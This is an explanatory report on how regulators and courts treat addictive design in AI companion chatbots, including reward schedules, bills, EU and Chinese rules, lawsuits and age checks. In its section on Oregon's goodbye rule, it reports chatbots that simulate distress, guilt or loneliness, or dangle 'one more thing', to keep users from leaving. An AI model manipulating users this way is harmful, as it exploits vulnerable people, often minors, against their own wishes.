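California nearly adopted a legal restriction on variable-ratio rewards in companion chatbots. As it stood in July 2025, SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop these chatbots from giving any user rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". The second phrase describes a variable-ratio schedule almost exactly, and the Judiciary Committee's analysis called the whole arrangement a "variable reinforcement schedule".

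It was never clear what counted as a reward. *SB 243* (2025), another analysis, by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gave the example of unsolicited messages such as "I miss you". An unusually good reply might also count, and every chatbot that samples its replies produces those unpredictably. The same sentence of the bill covered "encouraging increased engagement", which could describe almost any improvement to a product.

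The 4 September version of the bill no longer contained the reward clause. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), a later analysis, lists other amendments that weakened the bill by replacing independent audits with self-reporting and dropping the three-hourly notices for adults. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, gave four reasons for withdrawing its support, none of which was the removal of the reward clause.

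Several states revived the idea in 2026, but only for minors. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) prohibits "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals with the intent to encourage increased engagement". Nebraska's clause is almost identical, and a 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Conversational AI Services Act*, repeats it.

Because this clause names points, it is much clearer than California's draft, but also much narrower. A company could still give a teenager points for every tenth message, or a badge for using the chatbot 30 days in a row, because both rewards are predictable. A daily streak could easily do more to bring someone back than an occasional surprise. The most common comparison with slot machines treats a good reply as the payout, and the clause doesn't obviously cover replies because they aren't points.

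The law's wording leaves it unclear whether random character cards count as rewards at unpredictable intervals. The buyer gets a card immediately after every purchase, so only the card's value is unpredictable. But a court could reasonably decide that rare cards qualify.

Oregon's law requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent rewards or affirmations, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise", that are meant to reinforce behaviour or maximise the time a minor spends with an AI companion. The word "affirmations" could cover praise and agreement, and therefore some ways of tuning a model to increase engagement. A company's own papers or test records could be the best evidence of its purpose.

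Colorado may have ended up with a broader rule as well. An April 2026 draft, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), mentioned unpredictable intervals. The official summary of the enacted law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), refers to points or rewards to encourage engagement, without mentioning intervals. Healthier Colorado (2026), a group that supported the law, says it covers streaks and badges. But the summary may leave out important qualifications, and courts will go by the wording of the statute.

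Oregon also has the most direct rule on how chatbots respond to goodbyes. When a minor wants to end a conversation, cut down on use or delete an account, the company must take reasonable measures to prevent messages that simulate distress or loneliness or try to arouse guilt or sympathy. This covers most of the manipulative replies that De Freitas and colleagues tested, and probably Character.AI's warning that users would lose the love they had shared. But it seems not to cover the most effective of those replies, the promise of "one more thing", because that appeals to curiosity rather than guilt.

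### Rules in the EU and China

The EU has no specific rule on compulsive chatbot use, but Article 5 of its AI Act bans some manipulative systems for users of all ages. A company may not use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make informed decisions and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The article also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. These bans have applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

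The requirement of significant harm makes the ban hard to apply. A clingy farewell message that keeps someone in a chat for 82 seconds does not meet it. A companion whose messages disrupt a teenager's sleep for months might meet it, but a regulator would have to link the harm to the technique, and there is rarely enough research so far to do that. Loneliness is also not on the list of vulnerabilities, although a lawyer could argue that it is part of someone's social situation.

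Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports that EU negotiators agreed in the spring to simplify parts of the Act before that date. This disclosure is useful, but many people who described compulsive use on Reddit already knew they were talking to software.

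In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed going further for adults, with draft rules for services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. The draft required providers to remind users after two hours of continuous use, let them leave easily, and step in when they showed signs of dependence. It also prohibited services designed to replace users' social relationships or make users dependent. Larger services, such as those with a million registered users, had to carry out a security assessment.

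To detect dependence, a company would have to watch its users closely, which raises the privacy problems already described. A two-hour reminder is easier to comply with, and it would reach a teenager who talks to an AI companion for two and a half hours a night.

### The Addictive Design Act

In July 2026, Representative Becca Balint, a Democrat from Vermont, introduced a bill to ban chatbots with "addictive design features" for users under 18. The U.S. Congress' *Addictive Design Act of 2026* (2026) defines these as elements meant to mimic human behaviour, build an emotional relationship or ensure that the user continues. It lists six examples:

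- typing bubbles
- avatars
- storing and using personal information from earlier conversations
- requiring more engagement or payment to continue a conversation
- maintaining a conversation for more than two hours
- impersonating a real person, living or dead

The evidence behind this list is uneven. Long conversations and simulated relationships come up often in accounts of compulsive use, but no study appears to show that typing bubbles or avatars make people lose control. Memory can deepen an attachment to a companion, and it also lets a maths tutor remember that a student struggles with fractions. The bill's definition depends on a feature's purpose, so a tutor's memory might be legal, but the list doesn't address such uses.

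The ban on requiring payment to continue would address one resemblance to gambling, the sale of more credits in the middle of a task. It could also lead companies to let teenagers continue for free, which would remove a stopping point. The two-hour limit would still provide one within a single conversation, but a teenager could get around it by opening a new conversation.

A company would pay $5,000 for each violation, but a related series of events counts as one violation. If a company released the same feature to a million teenagers, a court might well treat this as a single violation, and the penalty would be half a cent per teenager. Oddly, refusing to give data to a government-funded research project could cost up to $10 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the company to stop, which would be a much more serious threat than the $5,000 penalty.

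The bill also creates a task force to study the risks of chatbots for young people. For 2027 to 2032, it authorises $3 million for university research and $5 million for outreach to parents and teachers. This is a sensible response to weak evidence. But the bill states that restricting the listed features is "the only effective means" of dealing with the risks, before any of that research has begun.

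The bill's supporters include the American Psychiatric Association and the consumer group Public Citizen, according to *Addictive Design Act*, from Rep. Becca Balint's office. The House sent the bill to two committees.

Other federal bills had advanced further by late August 2026. Gluck and Fryc report that the House had passed the KIDS Act, which would require a disclosure every three hours that a chatbot is not human. A Senate committee had approved the CHATBOT Act. The Senate Commerce Committee's summary of the bill, *CHATBOT Act* (2026), criticises rewards, nudges and notifications that keep children in conversations.

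### The planned Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, is planning a Digital Fairness Act to update online consumer protection. It has asked the public about dark patterns, addictive design, loot boxes and virtual currencies, so the act could cover chatbot messages that pressure users to stay when they try to leave, as well as confusing AI credits. It could also protect adults, which most American rules on rewards do not.

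The public consultation ended in October 2025, and the Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on the text, so new duties for AI companies are probably years away.

### Lawsuits over addictive design

Some families have sued chatbot companies under existing law. They argue that a chatbot is a product, that features encouraging dependence are a design defect, and that the company should pay for the resulting harm.

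The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI companion. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge accepted that Character.AI could be a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

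Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026) reports that Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and another over the death of a 13-year-old in Colorado, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. The terms are secret. The settlement shows that such cases can cost companies something, but it sets no precedent on addictive design, and the companies may have settled for reasons unrelated to the strength of that claim.

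The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They claim that ChatGPT's design was defective, citing features such as its memory and human-like empathy. Tobey and colleagues note that families and state attorneys general continue to file cases over self-harm, violence and emotional dependence.

These lawsuits are about the worst outcomes, and they concern how the chatbots responded to suicidal users as much as how long users spent talking to them. Someone who lost sleep and failed an exam would find it much harder to sue. The likely damages would rarely justify the cost of expert witnesses, and the company could argue that the user already slept badly.

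Lawsuits can produce useful evidence because a court can order a company to hand over internal messages and test results. These might show whether the company knew that a feature prolonged use and what it did about it. A confidential settlement usually keeps much of this evidence from the public.

### Free speech

American companies can challenge many of these rules under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In its analysis of SB 243, the Judiciary Committee raised this concern even about the annual reports on suicidal users. An appeals court had recently blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated controversial content.

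According to the same analysis, courts had blocked California's restrictions on addictive social media feeds for minors. In September 2025, two months after the analysis, an appeals court allowed most of those restrictions to take effect. The ruling is encouraging for laws that regulate how a product works. A ban on awarding points is probably easier to defend than a ban on chatbots expressing loneliness, because a court can apply the first without considering what the chatbot says.

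State laws also face political opposition. In December 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order aimed at curbing state regulation of AI. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, the ABA Journal reports.

### Finding out who is a minor

TechNet, a technology industry group, and its allies told California lawmakers that duties towards minors would force companies to check everyone's age, which would reduce privacy. States have compromised in different ways. California's duties apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor. The Tech Oversight Project says companies can easily ignore that standard. Oregon's duties also apply when a company has reason to believe that a user is a minor. Colorado requires companies to estimate users' ages.

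Age estimates will be wrong for many people. Suppose a service has a million users, a tenth of them minors, and its software classifies 95% of both minors and adults correctly. It will identify 95,000 minors and miss 5,000, but it will also treat 45,000 adults as minors, about a third of everyone it restricts. Misclassifying adults matters little if they only get a break reminder, but a great deal if they lose access to an AI companion or have to upload identity documents.

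The Addictive Design Act would require companies that check ages to collect only the data they need and delete it within 24 hours. These limits would reduce the damage from a data breach, though some adults would still refuse to show identification to a chatbot company.

### Lonely users

Rules that make AI companions less warm could hurt people who benefit from these companions, such as the Replika users who said they felt supported. A teenager with no one else to talk to might be worse off if a companion could no longer remember earlier conversations.

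This is a good reason to prefer narrow rules. A ban on memory could take away much of what lonely users value. Oregon's rule on goodbyes would take away very little that they need, because a companion can remember a user's exam and ask how it went without pleading with the user to stay when they say goodnight.

Restricting only minors' use reduces this drawback but leaves adults with little protection, and many participants in the available studies of compulsive use were adults. Lawmakers can still have good reasons to start with children, since courts and voters accept more protection for them.

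### Licences, data and levies

Gambling laws give regulators powers that chatbot laws mostly do not. In Britain, a company needs a licence to offer gambling, and the Gambling Commission can fine it or take the licence away. The Commission also collects data on revenue, sessions and spins. Since April 2025, operators have had to pay a levy of 0.1% to 1.1% of their gambling revenue to fund research, prevention and treatment. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year, with a fifth going to research.

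| Power | Gambling in Britain | AI chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Required to operate | Not required by the state laws described here |
| Data | Regular figures on how much people play and lose | Mainly reports on suicide procedures and crisis referrals |
| Research funding | Levy on operators | No levy; New York's fines help fund suicide prevention |

Regulators will learn little about compulsive use from the reports California requires. From July 2027, companies must report how many times they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for suicidal users. The law limits the reports to this information, so the state will not learn from them how many people chat for five hours a night or how many dismiss every reminder. Colorado's April draft would have let the attorney general ask for further figures, but only on how well the safeguards work.

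American regulators can sometimes demand more information. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies with companion chatbots to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement. Such an inquiry can reveal a lot, but it happens once, while gambling companies report to the Gambling Commission regularly.

Licensing AI companies over compulsive use would be hard to justify at present. Gambling is fairly easy to define, but a licence for conversational AI could apply to homework helpers, search tools and small companies whose products have no harmful features. A licence also gives large companies an advantage, because they can afford the lawyers. Nobody yet knows whether compulsive use is common enough to warrant licensing.

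Requiring companies to share data would cost much less and would help answer that question. A law could require large chatbot companies to publish how long sessions last, how much use occurs between midnight and 5 a.m., and how often people override limits they set themselves. It could also require them to give independent researchers the results of experiments that changed how long people used the product. The Addictive Design Act would let some university researchers request anonymised data, but only about young people and only for projects with a grant under the act.

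A small levy on revenue could pay for the research. At a rate of 0.1%, a company with $10 billion in annual sales would contribute $10 million a year, more than three times what the Addictive Design Act authorises for research from 2027 to 2032. An independent body would have to award the money, because researchers who depend on a company for funding may be reluctant to publish findings that could hurt its sales.
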